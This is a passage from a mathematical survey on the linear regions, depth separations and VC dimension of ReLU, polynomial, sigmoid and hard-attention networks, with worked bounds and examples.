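*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) showed that composing layers can produce exponentially many linear regions, but left open how many parameter settings come close to a given number of regions. As they trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, to a test accuracy of 95 to 98 percent, Hanin and Rolnick counted the linear regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The count started close to the number of units, fell slightly early in training, then rose again, and stayed within a small constant factor of its initial value over 20 epochs. At about one region per unit, a network with three hidden layers of 20 units has around 60 regions on a line, while the maximum is 21³ = 9,261.

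*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) reports the same result in two dimensions. A plane through the origin and two training images contained about N²/2 regions for a network with N units, or about 1,800 for N = 60. The count stayed close to this during training, even when the task was to memorise data, where more regions would help. According to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), some of these experiments suggest that shallow networks have slightly more regions than deep ones of the same size.

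A unit creates a new boundary on a line wherever its input crosses the threshold at which it switches on. For the number of pieces to grow exponentially, that input has to cross the threshold on nearly every existing piece, as it does in the triangle map. This takes either very large slopes or precise coordination between the weights, and random weights provide neither. The coordination is also fragile. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network, most of its teeth disappeared.

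These experiments used small networks and a simple task, and the theory does not guarantee that slopes stay moderate during training. But the results make it unlikely that the benefit of depth in such networks comes from having more linear regions.

### Depth in layered forests

Boosted trees do worse than deep networks in the separation theorem because an ensemble only adds its trees' outputs. A deep forest instead arranges trees in layers and passes each layer's predictions to the next as additional features. *The Role of Depth, Width, and Tree Size* (Lyu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified version with one small tree per layer. The inputs are n whole numbers between 1 and p, and the label depends on whether their sum is even or odd.

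The layered version needs at most 10pn parameters, since each layer only has to update the parity with one more input. A single tree needs at least p^n/2 parameters, even if it is allowed to be wrong on a quarter of the inputs. For p = 2 and n = 20, these bounds are 400 and 524,288 parameters. The proof resembles that of the counting lemma, with boxes in place of intervals. Each leaf of a tree covers a box of inputs, in which the numbers of odd and even sums differ by at most one. A leaf therefore gets at most one more input right than wrong, so a tree with L leaves is wrong on at least (p^n − L)/2 inputs.

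Lyu and colleagues prove a lower bound of p^n for an ordinary forest of small trees that take a majority vote, but the bound applies only if the forest makes no errors. A much smaller forest might still be right on most inputs.

Learning the function is again harder than representing it. If all inputs are equally likely, no early split makes the labels in the leaves purer, so the usual greedy algorithm has no basis for choosing one. Lyu and colleagues therefore used a non-uniform distribution in their simulations. With eight input variables, four layered trees reached 99 percent accuracy with 63 leaves in total, while a random forest of 19 trees needed 51,972.

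### Separations in high dimension

Eldan and Shamir proved a different kind of separation, between networks with one hidden layer and networks with two (called depth 2 and depth 3 in the literature, which counts the output layer). In their result, the number of inputs d grows rather than the number of layers. Their target is approximately a function of the distance from the origin, and it oscillates only polynomially often in d. A network with one hidden layer can match that many oscillations along any single line with polynomially many units, so crossing numbers can't rule it out. But the network must match the target in all directions at once, and each hidden unit varies in only one direction. Eldan and Shamir use Fourier analysis to show that this takes exponentially many units.

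Crossing-number bounds also cannot prove an exponential gap between networks that differ by one layer. A ReLU network with l hidden layers of width w has at most (1 + w)^l pieces on a line. A network with one fewer layer has the same bound if its width is about (1 + w)^(l/(l−1)), which is at most (1 + w)² for l ≥ 2.

The high-dimensional results also have problems with scale. Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, note that if we rescale Eldan and Shamir's target to have bounded slope on a domain of constant size, the result rules out only errors of order d^(−5). They prove a separation with constant slope and constant error on the unit ball, if the shallower network's weights are at most exponential in d. Their proof starts from a known lower bound for circuits of threshold gates.

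For a decade, the only known exponential separations between two fixed depths were those where the shallower network had one hidden layer. In August 2026, Safran proved one for every pair of adjacent depths. For each k ≥ 2, a network of depth k + 1 and width O(d⁴) computes a function that a network of depth k can approximate with a mean squared error below 1/24 only if its width exceeds 2^d/(2d(k − 1)).

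The construction places 2^d small copies of a hard function so that no hyperplane meets more than d of them. A first layer with w units is therefore nonlinear on at most wd copies. On the rest, it merges with the second layer, leaving a network with one layer fewer. Repeating the argument eventually leaves a linear function, which cannot approximate a simple triangular bump. As with the triangle map, each extra layer multiplies the number of copies, but by 2^d instead of 2.

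This result also involves an exponential scale, since its inputs lie exponentially far from the origin if the slope is at most 1. Removing that scale may be very hard. Vardi and Shamir showed that for k ≥ 4, proving such a separation on a domain of moderate size would solve long-standing open problems about threshold circuits.

*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) again uses a counting argument, this time for networks whose n inputs are all 0 or 1. The target function is the square root of a product of primes, where each input decides whether one of the first n primes is included. A network of constant width and depth n + 1 computes it exactly. In any ReLU network, the output is a sum of contributions from paths, and the input values only determine which paths contribute. The target's 2^n outputs are linearly independent over the rational numbers,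 so the network needs at least 2^n paths. Its width w and depth D must therefore satisfy w^D = Ω(2^n). This bound applies only to exact computation. Threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute the target to exponentially high precision.

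## The VC dimension of networks with piecewise polynomial gates

Crossing numbers limit what a single network can compute, while the VC dimension depends on how many labellings of a given set of inputs a network can produce as its parameters vary. Warren's bound limits this number in one application when the output at each input is a polynomial in the parameters. Here the output is only piecewise polynomial, because units switch from one piece of their activation to another as the parameters change. We therefore cut the parameter space into regions on which no unit switches at any of the given inputs, and apply Warren's bound on each region.

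### Two ReLU units

Take the four-parameter network f(x) = w₃σ(w₁x) + w₄σ(w₂x) from the discussion of gates, with the label 1[f(x) ≥ 1/2], and fix the inputs −1, 1 and 2. The first unit is active at positive inputs if w₁ > 0 and at negative inputs if w₁ < 0, and the second unit depends on w₂ in the same way. The signs of w₁ and w₂ therefore divide the parameter space into four regions, and on each region the three outputs are fixed polynomials.

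| Region | f(−1) | f(1) | f(2) | Labellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ > 0, w₂ > 0 | 0 | w₁w₃ + w₂w₄ | 2(w₁w₃ + w₂w₄) | 3 |
| w₁ > 0, w₂ ≤ 0 | −w₂w₄ | w₁w₃ | 2w₁w₃ | 6 |
| w₁ ≤ 0, w₂ > 0 | −w₁w₃ | w₂w₄ | 2w₂w₄ | 6 |
| w₁ ≤ 0, w₂ ≤ 0 | −w₁w₃ − w₂w₄ | 0 | 0 | 2 |

On every region f(2) = 2f(1), so the input 2 gets label 1 whenever the input 1 does. In the first region the input −1 always gets label 0, which leaves 000, 001 and 011. In the second and third regions −1 can get either label, so each region allows six labellings. The counts for all regions add up to 17, but many labellings occur in several regions, and only six are distinct.

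The network therefore does not shatter these three inputs. It shatters no other three either, because any three inputs include 0 or two inputs with the same sign. The input 0 always gets label 0, and of two inputs with the same sign, the one farther from zero gets label 1 whenever the nearer one does. The network shatters −1 and 1, so its VC dimension is 2.

For larger networks we can't list the regions, so we bound their number. With m inputs, the first layer has 2m tests, w₁x_j and w₂x_j, of degree 1 in two variables. By Warren's bound, they create at most 2(2em)² regions. On each region, the m polynomials f(x_j) − 1/2 have degree 2 in four variables, so they have at most 2(em)⁴ sign patterns. Multiplying the two bounds, we get at most 16e⁶m⁶ labellings, which is less than 2^m for m ≥ 46. The VC dimension is therefore at most 45. This is far above the true value of 2 but below the 62 we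 get from applying the Goldberg–Jerrum theorem to the network's five tests.

### Cutting the parameter space layer by layer

Consider a network with L layers, kᵢ units in layer i, and an activation function with b breakpoints. Let Wᵢ be the number of parameters that can affect the inputs of the units in layer i. Fix m data points x₁, …, x_m.

1. At each data point, the input of a first-layer unit is a polynomial of degree 1 in the parameters. Subtracting each breakpoint from it gives b polynomials whose signs determine which piece of the activation applies. The layer has mk₁b such polynomials, and each of their sign patterns defines one region of the parameter space.
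2. Within a region, every first-layer unit applies one fixed piece at each data point, so its output is a fixed polynomial. The inputs of the second layer are then fixed polynomials too, and their signs relative to the breakpoints cut the region further.
3. We repeat this up to layer L − 1. On each of the final regions, the network's output at each data point is a single polynomial, and one more application of Warren's bound limits the number of labellings.

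The polynomials in step 2 differ from region to region. But each of them is defined on the whole parameter space, so Warren's bound for the whole space also limits the number of sign patterns within the region. If the inputs of layer i have degree at most Dᵢ in the parameters, layer i multiplies the count by at most

2(2e·m·kᵢ·b·Dᵢ / Wᵢ)^(Wᵢ).

The product of these factors over all L layers bounds the growth function. If the network shatters the m points, the product is at least 2^m, and taking logarithms gives

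m ≤ L + Σᵢ Wᵢ log₂(2e·m·kᵢ·b·Dᵢ / Wᵢ).

The right-hand side grows only like log m, so the inequality fails once m is large enough. (Warren's bound needs at least as many polynomials as variables. This holds if m is at least the sum of the Wᵢ, and a smaller m already satisfies the final bound.)

### Telgarsky's bound

Telgarsky carries out this argument for (t, α, β) gates. For a network with p parameters, l layers and m gates in total, the VC dimension is at most

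6p(l + 1) · (ln(2p(l + 1)) + ln(8emtα) + l ln β).

Each layer multiplies the degree by at most β, so the tests in layer i have degree at most αβ^(i−1) in the parameters. The network therefore produces at most (8enmtαβ^l)^(p(l+1)) labellings of n data points, by multiplying Warren's bounds for the l layers and for the final signs. To solve for n, Telgarsky bounds ln n from above by a straight line, which produces the factor 6.

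This bound covers networks that mix ReLU units with maximum gates. It also covers networks that reuse parameters, such as convolutional networks, which apply one small set of weights at every position of an image. In the bound, p counts each distinct parameter once.

The last term in the brackets, l ln β, is the logarithm of the degree. For ReLU with variable weights, β = 2. In deep networks this term dominates, so the bound grows like pl².

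### Slower growth of the degree

In a ReLU network, the inputs of layer i have degree at most i in the parameters, rather than 2^i. The bound depends on the logarithm of the degree, so a term of order L becomes one of order log L. Bartlett and colleagues use this to reduce WL² to WL log W.

They also keep track of where the parameters are. Layer i depends only on the parameters in layers 1 to i, so Wᵢ can be much smaller than W. Their *effective depth* is

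L̄ = (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_L) / W.

A parameter in layer i counts towards Wᵢ and every later term, so it adds L − i + 1 to the sum. The effective depth is therefore the average number of layers from a parameter to the output, including the parameter's own layer. It is close to 1 if almost all parameters are in the last layer, close to L if almost all are in the first, and (L + 1)/2 if every layer has the same number.

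For ReLU networks with more than two units, Bartlett and colleagues prove that the VC dimension is at most

L + L̄W · log₂(4eR · log₂(2eR)), where R = k₁ + 2k₂ + … + Lk_L.

According to this bound, parameters near the input contribute more than parameters near the output, because more layers can process their effects.

For threshold units, which output 0 or 1, depth makes almost no difference. Each layer's outputs are constant on each region, so the net inputs to the next layer's units depend only on the next layer's parameters. Each parameter then counts once, so the Wᵢ sum to W and the effective depth is 1.

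### A network with 88,701 parameters

Consider a ReLU network with 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image), two hidden layers of 100 units and one output. The layers have 78,500, 10,100 and 101 parameters, so W₁ = 78,500, W₂ = 88,600 and W₃ = 88,701. Dividing their sum, 255,801, by W₃ gives an effective depth of about 2.88. With R = 100 + 200 + 3 = 303, the bound is about 3.86 million. Telgarsky's formula gives about 52.4 million with p = 88,701, l = 3, m = 201, t = 1 and α = β = 2.

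| Method | Upper bound on the VC dimension |
|---|---|
| Degree doubles per layer, closed formula | 52.4 million |
| Degree doubles per layer, count solved numerically | 14.1 million |
| Degree grows by one per layer, closed formula | 3.86 million |
| Degree grows by one per layer, count solved numerically | 3.31 million |
| Threshold units in place of ReLU, closed formula | 1.28 million |

Most of the gap between 52.4 million and 3.86 million is unrelated to degrees. Solving for the number of data points numerically, without the straight line, reduces 52.4 million to 14.1 million. The largest part of the remaining difference arises because Telgarsky's simplified count omits the division by the number of variables in Warren's bound. With only three layers, replacing the degree factor of 16 by 3 would lower the 14.1 million by about 6 percent. With the same numbers of parameters and gates,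 the degree term in Telgarsky's formula would outweigh the other two only in networks of about 36 layers or more.

Counting bits gives a smaller upper bound than any of the ReLU rows. If a computer stores each parameter in 32 bits, the network can compute at most 2^(32W) different functions, so its VC dimension is at most 32W, or about 2.84 million. The sign-pattern bounds hold for parameters of unlimited precision, and this network is too small for them to improve on the bit count.

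The bound on the growth function also limits how well the network can fit random labels, and Telgarsky proves a general theorem of this kind. Suppose we label n data points by tossing coins. By Hoeffding's inequality, a fixed labelling is wrong on fewer than a quarter of them with probability at most e^(−n/8), which is e^(−2,875,000) for 23 million points. The network can produce at most about e^(2,793,000) labellings of that many points, so the probability that some choice of parameters gets fewer than a quarter of the labels wrong is at most about e^(−82,000). The deep networks that compute the iterated triangle map have the same limitation. They can produce one labelling that shallow networks can't approximate, but they can produce very few of all possible labellings.

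*Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) applies the partition argument to data with C classes. Comparing the output with C − 1 thresholds determines the class, so each data point contributes C − 1 polynomials in the last step. To fit every assignment of classes to T points, the network must produce C^T labellings. Therefore, T is at most of the order of the width squared times the depth squared, up to logarithmic factors.

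### Known rates

The table gives the best bounds up to constant factors, for a fixed number of pieces. Each lower bound holds for some network of the given size, but not necessarily for all of them.

| Units | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant (thresholds) | W log W | W log W |
| Piecewise linear | WL log W | WL log(W/L) |
| Polynomial with one piece, degree d ≥ 2 | WL log d | WL log d |
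| Piecewise polynomial, fixed degree ≥ 2 | WL² + WL log W | WL log(W/L) |
| Piecewise linear, in terms of the number of units | WU | WU |

For piecewise linear units, the two bounds have the same order unless the number of layers L is close to the number of parameters W. For example, if L is at most √W, then log(W/L) is at least half of log W. When L is proportional to W, an older upper bound of order W² matches the lower bound.

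The upper bound WU also holds for higher degrees. Bartlett and colleagues prove it by applying the Goldberg–Jerrum theorem to the single formula for the whole network described earlier. The logarithm of the number of tests in that formula is proportional to U. For the 784-input network, this method gives a bound of about 58.8 million, which is too large to be useful. The WU bound is better than WL log W only when the network has fewer than about log W units per layer.

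*Tight Bounds for the VC-Dimension of Piecewise Polynomial Networks* (Sakurai, 1998) states an upper bound of order WU log q + WL log d for activations with q pieces of degree at most d. For fixed q and d, this is of order WU, the bound that Bartlett and colleagues later presented as an improvement on W².

### More than one label per parameter

The VC dimension of a network of threshold units can grow faster than linearly in W. *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension* (Maass, 1994) gives a network with two hidden layers, at most 17n² edges and a VC dimension of at least n² log₂ n. This disproved the conjecture that the VC dimension is proportional to W, which had seemed plausible because a single threshold unit with w incoming weights has VC dimension w + 1.

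The construction stores log₂ n labels per weight. The inputs encode two whole numbers p and q between 1 and n, together with the index of a binary digit. For each q, the network holds a list of n weights that contains every whole number from 1 to n once. Pairs of threshold units compare p with each weight in the list to find the position of the weight equal to p. The log₂ n binary digits of this position serve as labels.

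A list without repetitions can't produce an arbitrary table of labels. Maass therefore combines the digits from two lists, so that the label is 1 exactly when the digits differ. Two lists can encode any table for half of the values of p, and another two can encode it for the other half.

The constants in this construction make the effect very small. By Maass's count of the edges, the lower bound first exceeds the number of edges at n = 2^17, when the network has about 275 billion edges.

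### Bit extraction

In deep ReLU networks, one parameter can encode many labels. Suppose the inputs are pairs (j, i), where j runs from 1 to N and i from 1 to B. A network can produce any binary labels for these NB inputs using N parameters a₁, …, a_N between 0 and 1, each with B binary digits, where the i-th digit of a_j is the label of (j, i). The first unit selects a_j, and the rest of the network extracts its digits and outputs the i-th.

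For example, the labels 1, 0, 1, 1 give a_j = 0.1011 in binary, or 11/16. The first digit is 1 because a_j ≥ 1/2. Doubling a_j and subtracting the digit leaves 6/16. This is below 1/2, so the second digit is 0, and doubling gives 12/16. The same steps give a third digit of 1, leaving 8/16, and a fourth digit of 1, leaving 0.

A ReLU network is continuous, so it can't jump from 0 to 1 at 1/2. But the numbers involved are multiples of 2^(−B), so the network can rise from 0 to 1 between 1/2 − 2^(−B) and 1/2 and still extract every digit correctly.

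Extracting one digit at a time was already known to give a lower bound of order WL. Bartlett and colleagues extract r digits at a time, by testing in parallel which of 2^r equal intervals contains the number. Each such block takes five layers, and the whole network has 3 + 5⌈B/r⌉ layers and

2 + N + 4B + ⌈B/r⌉ · ((11 + r)2^r + 2r + 2)

parameters. For N = 1,000 and B = 20, extracting one digit at a time takes 103 layers and 1,642 parameters. With four digits at a time, it takes 28 layers and 2,332 parameters. Both networks shatter 20,000 inputs, which is 12 per parameter for the deeper network and nearly 9 for the other.

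If r is about half of log₂(W/L), the extraction blocks use only a small fraction of the parameters, and most of the W parameters can store labels. Each of these stores a number of digits proportional to L log(W/L), so the VC dimension is at least of order WL log(W/L). Nearly all parameters of these networks are in the first layer, where parameters also contribute most to the upper bound. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) points out that transformers inherit this lower bound because they contain ReLU networks as a special case.

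### Why bit extraction can't go further

A network's crossing number limits how many binary digits it can extract from one parameter. To extract the last digit of a B-digit binary number, the network must distinguish even from odd whole numbers between 0 and 2^B − 1. As the number increases through this range, the output must cross 1/2 at least 2^B − 1 times.

Bartlett and colleagues combine this with their bound on the crossings of a network with W parameters and L layers. For activations with p pieces of degree at most d, where d ≥ 1, they get

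B ≤ L · log₂(13p · d^((L+1)/2) · W/L).

For ReLU, p = 2 and d = 1, so B is at most L log₂(26W/L). A network with a million parameters and ten layers can extract at most 213 digits from each parameter. Since at most W parameters can store digits, bit extraction can't shatter more than WL log₂(26W/L) inputs. This has the same order as Bartlett and colleagues' lower bound. The argument doesn't rule out another construction that shatters more.

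### The gap for higher degrees

A squared ReLU, max{0, z}², doubles the degree of its input, and multiplying by the next layer's weight adds one, so the degrees are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. Their logarithms grow in proportion to the number of layers, which adds the WL² term to the upper bound. *Differentiable Neural Networks with RePU Activation* (2023) gives an explicit bound of 3pDS(D + log₂ U) on the pseudo-dimension of networks whose units compute max{0, z}^p, where D is the depth, S the number of parameters and U the number of units.

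Replacing ReLUs with squared ReLUs hardly changes the bound for shallow networks. For the 784-input network, the bound would rise from 3.86 million to 3.99 million. But for a network with 100 inputs and 99 hidden layers of 100 units, the bound would become about 4.6 times as large.

The WL² term arises only when the degree grows and the parameter space must also be cut at each layer. If the activation is a single polynomial of degree d, no cutting is necessary. The output is then a polynomial in the parameters of degree at most of order d^L, and a single application of Warren's bound gives WL log d. Sakurai proves a matching lower bound by repeatedly applying the map z ↦ (16/3)z(1 − z). For any sequence of binary digits, there is a starting value whose iterates lie above 3/4 when the digit is 1 and below 1/4 when it is 0. One parameter can therefore store a long sequence of labels, which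 the network recovers by iterating the map.

For piecewise polynomial units, Sakurai states a lower bound of order WL log(dqU/L) but only outlines the proof. This bound matches the upper bounds if the number of layers is fixed or proportional to the number of units. Between these cases, the gap can be large. For example, a network with 1,000 layers of 1,000 units has about a billion parameters, and L² + L log₂ W is then about 50 times L log₂(W/L), ignoring constant factors.

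Bartlett and colleagues write that closing this gap requires fundamentally new techniques because bit extraction has reached its limit, but their crossing bound shows such a limit only for piecewise linear units. For degree 2, the bound allows an additional L(L + 1)/2 digits per parameter. With a million parameters and 100 layers, this raises the limit from about 1,800 digits to about 6,850. If some network could extract that many, bit extraction would give a lower bound of order WL² and close the gap. The crossing bound allows such a network but does not show that one exists.

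The gap appears to remain open in late 2026. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) lists WL log W + WL² as the upper bound for piecewise polynomial activations. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (October 2026) still relies on the older bounds of order W² and L²W ln(2W) for powers of ReLU. Tepakbong, Fan and colleagues (2026) address a separate problem in *H²(Ω) A Priori Error Bounds for Boundary-Adapted PINNs Solving Elliptic Dirichlet Problems*. They prove new bounds for the derivatives of squared-ReLU networks, which they need because their networks are trained to satisfy differential equations.

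### How large a network must be to approximate smooth functions

Upper bounds on the VC dimension also show that small networks can't approximate all smooth functions well. The argument, which Yarotsky applied to ReLU networks in 2017, builds functions out of separate bumps.

If a single network architecture can approximate every function on [0, 1]^d of slope at most 1 with error below 1/(4N), its VC dimension is at least N^d. To prove this, we divide the cube into N^d equal smaller cubes and give each centre an arbitrary label, 0 or 1. We then define a function that is a pyramid of height 1/(2N) on each small cube whose centre has label 1, falling to zero at the cube's faces, and is zero everywhere else. This function has slope at most 1, so the architecture can approximate it with error below 1/(4N). The network's output is then above 1/(4N) at the centres with label 1 and below 1/(4N)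 at the others. Since the labels were arbitrary, the architecture can produce every labelling of the N^d centres.

For six inputs and N = 10, there are a million centres, and the error must be below 0.025. The bound for ReLU networks implies that every three-layer network with at most 14,000 parameters has a VC dimension below 965,000. So a three-layer ReLU network needs more than 14,000 parameters to approximate all these functions to this accuracy. Each additional input multiplies the number of centres by ten.

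If the functions must have s bounded derivatives, the bumps must be flatter, with height of order N^(−s). An error of ε then requires a VC dimension of at least order ε^(−d/s). A ReLU network with W parameters has VC dimension at most of order W², so W must be at least of order ε^(−d/(2s)), whatever the depth. For a fixed number of layers, W must be at least of order ε^(−d/s), up to a logarithmic factor. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* uses this argument for powers of ReLU and works out how the constants depend on the number of inputs.

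These lower bounds are nearly the best possible. A ReLU network of width w and depth L has about w²L parameters, so its VC dimension is at most of order w²L² log(wL). The worst-case error is therefore at least of order (wL)^(−2s/d), up to logarithmic factors. *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions* (Yang, 2024) proves that suitable networks achieve this rate for two broad families of smooth functions.

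With a fixed depth, the number of parameters W grows like w², so the error shrinks like W^(−s/d). With a fixed width, W grows like L, so the error shrinks like W^(−2s/d). For s = 1 and d = 2, doubling W therefore halves the error of a deep narrow network but reduces the error of a wide shallow one only by a factor of about 1.4. Yang's construction uses a form of bit extraction, in which the digits of the parameters store information about the function.

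Yang measures errors by averages, which don't depend on the values at finitely many points, so the argument with centres is not enough. *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (2022) shows how to derive lower bounds on average errors from the VC dimension and pseudo-dimension.

*Neural Networks With Dense Computational Graphs Are Not Universal Approximators* (2026) uses Yarotsky's lower bound on network size as one step in proving that, if the number of inputs is large enough, no dense ReLU architecture can approximate every function of slope at most 1. The result depends on the paper's conditions for a dense network, since ReLU networks of unrestricted size and weights can approximate any continuous function on the cube.

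Zhang determines the best possible rate for the networks mentioned earlier, in which M adjustable numbers determine P weights. For functions f with |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |x − y|^α, where 0 < α ≤ 1, the worst-case error has order (P · min{M, P})^(−α/d) when M ≥ 4 and P is large enough. Counting sign patterns shows that the pseudo-dimension is at most of order P · min{M, P}, and the bump argument turns this into a lower bound on the error. For the upper bound, Zhang constructs networks that extract digits from the adjustable numbers. Even with M = 4, the error goes to zero as P grows, because four real numbers can store unlimited information.

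The fast rates therefore require parameters of increasing precision. If each of the W parameters has only 32 bits, the VC dimension is at most 32W. By the bump argument, the worst-case error is then at least of order W^(−s/d), so no choice of depth can achieve the faster rate of W^(−2s/d).

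## Sigmoid, softmax and attention gates

Warren's bound applies only to polynomials, so it does not cover sigmoid units or the softmax in transformers' attention layers. If attention picks the highest score instead of using softmax, it becomes piecewise polynomial, and the VC bounds are almost as small as for ReLU networks. For functions with exponentials, a theorem of Khovanskii can replace the Milnor–Thom bound, but the resulting VC bounds are much larger, with wide gaps between upper and lower bounds.

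### Hard attention as a gate

A transformer processes a sequence of T tokens, such as words, and keeps one vector for each position. An attention head uses adjustable parameters to turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The score of position j for position i is the inner product of i's query and j's key. For each position i, softmax attention turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. Hard attention averages only the values at the positions with the highest score. Softmax attention approaches hard attention as we multiply all scores by a growing factor.

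As in the gate for the maximum, the signs of the T(T − 1)/2 differences between scores determine which score is highest. For a query q and two keys k₁ and k₂, the difference is q·(k₁ − k₂), which has degree 2 in the queries and keys. To detect ties, we also test the negative of each difference, for T(T − 1) tests in total. Given the results of these tests, the output is a fixed average of values. Hard attention over T positions is therefore a (T(T − 1), 2, 1)-semi-algebraic gate.

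*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, by Yang, Srebro and Li, studies classifiers made of hard attention and ReLU layers. For W parameters, L layers and context length T, the VC dimension is at most of order LW log(TW), and some architectures reach order LW log(TW/L).

The proof of the upper bound divides the parameter space layer by layer, as for ReLU networks. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so one head makes C(T+1, 3) comparisons per input, or about 167 million for T = 1,000. A layer has at most order W heads, so N inputs require order NWT³ comparisons, plus order NTW tests by ReLU units. The VC bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of tests, so the factor T³ adds 3W log T per layer.

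The degree also stays low, because attention scores only determine which values the head averages. A score multiplies a query by a key, so its degree is about twice that of the layer's inputs, but this doubling does not carry over to the next layer. But a gated ReLU multiplies one input by the ReLU of another and passes the doubled degree to the next layer. With gated ReLUs, as with squared ReLUs, the bound grows like L² instead of L.

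The bound depends only weakly on the context length. With a billion parameters, raising T from a thousand to a million increases log₂(TW) from about 40 to 50.

### Recursive lookup

The lower bound uses a form of bit extraction. A ReLU network needs about 2^r units to extract r binary digits at once, but hard attention can use the input as a lookup table.

Suppose T = 9, and let the positions t = 0, …, 7 hold the three binary digits of t. The last position holds a number r, and its score for position t is 2rt − t². This equals r² − (r − t)², so the integer closest to r has the highest score. To store the labels 1, 0, 1 for the first layer and 0, 1, 1 for the second, we read them as binary numbers with the lowest digit first, which gives 5 and 6, and set r = 5 + 6/18. The first layer attends to position 5 and can read any of the digits there. ReLU units then compute 18(r − 5) = 6, and the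 second layer attends to position 6.

Each input specifies a stored number, a layer and a digit. One number determines about L log₂ T labels, and the network can store order W numbers, so it shatters order LW log T inputs. Ordinary bit extraction with ReLU units gives the remaining LW log(W/L) term. An earlier lower bound of order log T, for a fixed number of parameters, did not settle whether log T multiplies the other factors or is added to them.

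### Learning from chains of thought

Language models often generate intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Yang, Srebro and Li ask how many examples it takes to learn the answer when a model reads T tokens and generates T′ more, the last of which is the answer. Each training example contains the input and all T′ generated tokens. They assume some transformer in the class generates all of these tokens correctly.

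The learning rule is *teacher forcing*, which here means choosing any transformer that correctly predicts every token in the training data from the correct tokens before it. Achieving an error of at most ε in the final answer takes on the order of LW log((T + T′)W)/ε examples, up to a factor of log(1/ε) and a term for the confidence level. This count doesn't measure how hard it is to find such a transformer.

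The upper bound again comes from counting sign patterns. A transformer reproduces a whole reference chain exactly when it predicts each token correctly from the reference tokens before it, so we can check T′ predictions on fixed inputs instead of following the transformer's own output. These extra predictions multiply the number of tests, but that number enters the bound only through a logarithm. An earlier general theorem by Joshi and colleagues would give an additional factor of log T′.

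No learning rule can do substantially better in the worst case. Yang, Srebro and Li construct transformers that write out a table of all binary strings of some length and then look up the answer in it. The table is the same whatever the labels are, so the intermediate tokens contain no information about the answers to new inputs. For some classes, every learning rule therefore needs at least order LW log((T + T′)W/L)/ε examples. It is not known how many examples learning takes if the data contain only the final answers.

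### Khovanskii's theorem

A sum of q exponentials, c₁e^(λ₁x) + … + c_q e^(λ_q x), with different exponents and nonzero coefficients, has at most q − 1 zeros. We can prove this by dividing the sum by e^(λ₁x), which doesn't change its zeros, and taking the derivative, which removes the first term. Between any two zeros of a function there is a zero of its derivative, so the function has at most one more zero than its derivative. Repeating the argument leaves a single exponential, which has no zeros.

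This also bounds the positive roots of polynomials with few terms. Substituting x = e^z turns x^1000 − 3x^17 + 1 into a sum of three exponentials, so the polynomial has at most two positive roots despite its degree of 1,000. Khovanskii called such polynomials "fewnomials" and extended the argument to several variables.

Take n equations in n unknowns, each a polynomial of degree at most D in the unknowns and in q exponentials of linear functions of them. The number of non-degenerate solutions is at most

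2^(q(q−1)/2) · D^n · (nD + 1)^q.

Without exponentials, this is Bezout's bound of D^n. If there are fewer equations than unknowns, Khovanskii's theorem gives a similar bound on the number of connected components of the solution set.

The first factor makes the bound very loose. For one equation of degree 1 in x and ten exponentials of x, the formula allows 2^55 solutions, or about 3.6 × 10^16. The derivative argument shows there are at most 11.

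### Sigmoid networks

Warren's proof uses the fact that the functions are polynomials only to bound the number of components of their common zeros. The other steps work for any smooth functions. *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks* (Karpinski and Macintyre, 1997) turned this observation into a general theorem.

Consider a class with W parameters in which s tests of smooth functions determine the label. Fixing the inputs turns the tests into functions of the parameters. Choose up to W of these functions and look at the set where each takes some prescribed value. If this set never has more than B components when it is smooth and has the expected dimension, then the VC dimension is at most

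2 log₂ B + (16 + 2 log₂ s)W.

For polynomials, Milnor's bound supplies B, and the result is of the same order as the Goldberg–Jerrum theorem.

In a sigmoid network, the exponentials are nested because the output of one unit appears in the exponent of the next. Khovanskii's theorem requires linear exponents, so Karpinski and Macintyre add two variables for each unit and each input, z for the weighted sum that enters the unit and y for its output. The equation y(1 + e^(−z)) = 1 connects them, and its exponent is linear in z. The other equations are polynomial because they set each z equal to a weighted sum of earlier outputs.

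At most W inputs matter at once, so a network with U units, including the output unit, leads to about UW exponentials. The logarithm of the first factor in Khovanskii's bound is then about (UW)²/2, and the VC dimension is at most of order (UW)². This was the first polynomial bound for sigmoid networks. Macintyre and Sontag had previously shown that the VC dimension is finite.

Replacing ReLUs with sigmoids in the network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units raises the bound from 3.86 million to about 3.2 × 10^14. Counting bits still gives a bound of 2.84 million if each parameter has 32 bits.

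In terms of W alone, the upper bound is of order W⁴, while Koiran and Sontag proved a lower bound of order W² for some sigmoid networks. Karpinski and Macintyre attribute the factor 2^(q(q−1)/2) to Khovanskii's technique of eliminating one variable at a time, and they suspect it can be lowered to about 2^(q log q). That would reduce the VC bound to order UW log(UW) and nearly close the gap.

The method also covers Pfaffian functions, whose derivatives are polynomials in the variables, the function itself and earlier functions in a finite chain. The sigmoid σ is Pfaffian because σ′ = σ − σ², and so is the arctangent. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample Complexity* (2026) notes that the sine is Pfaffian on every bounded interval but not on the whole line. This fits the earlier example of sin(ax), which needs arbitrarily many oscillations to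 shatter large sets.

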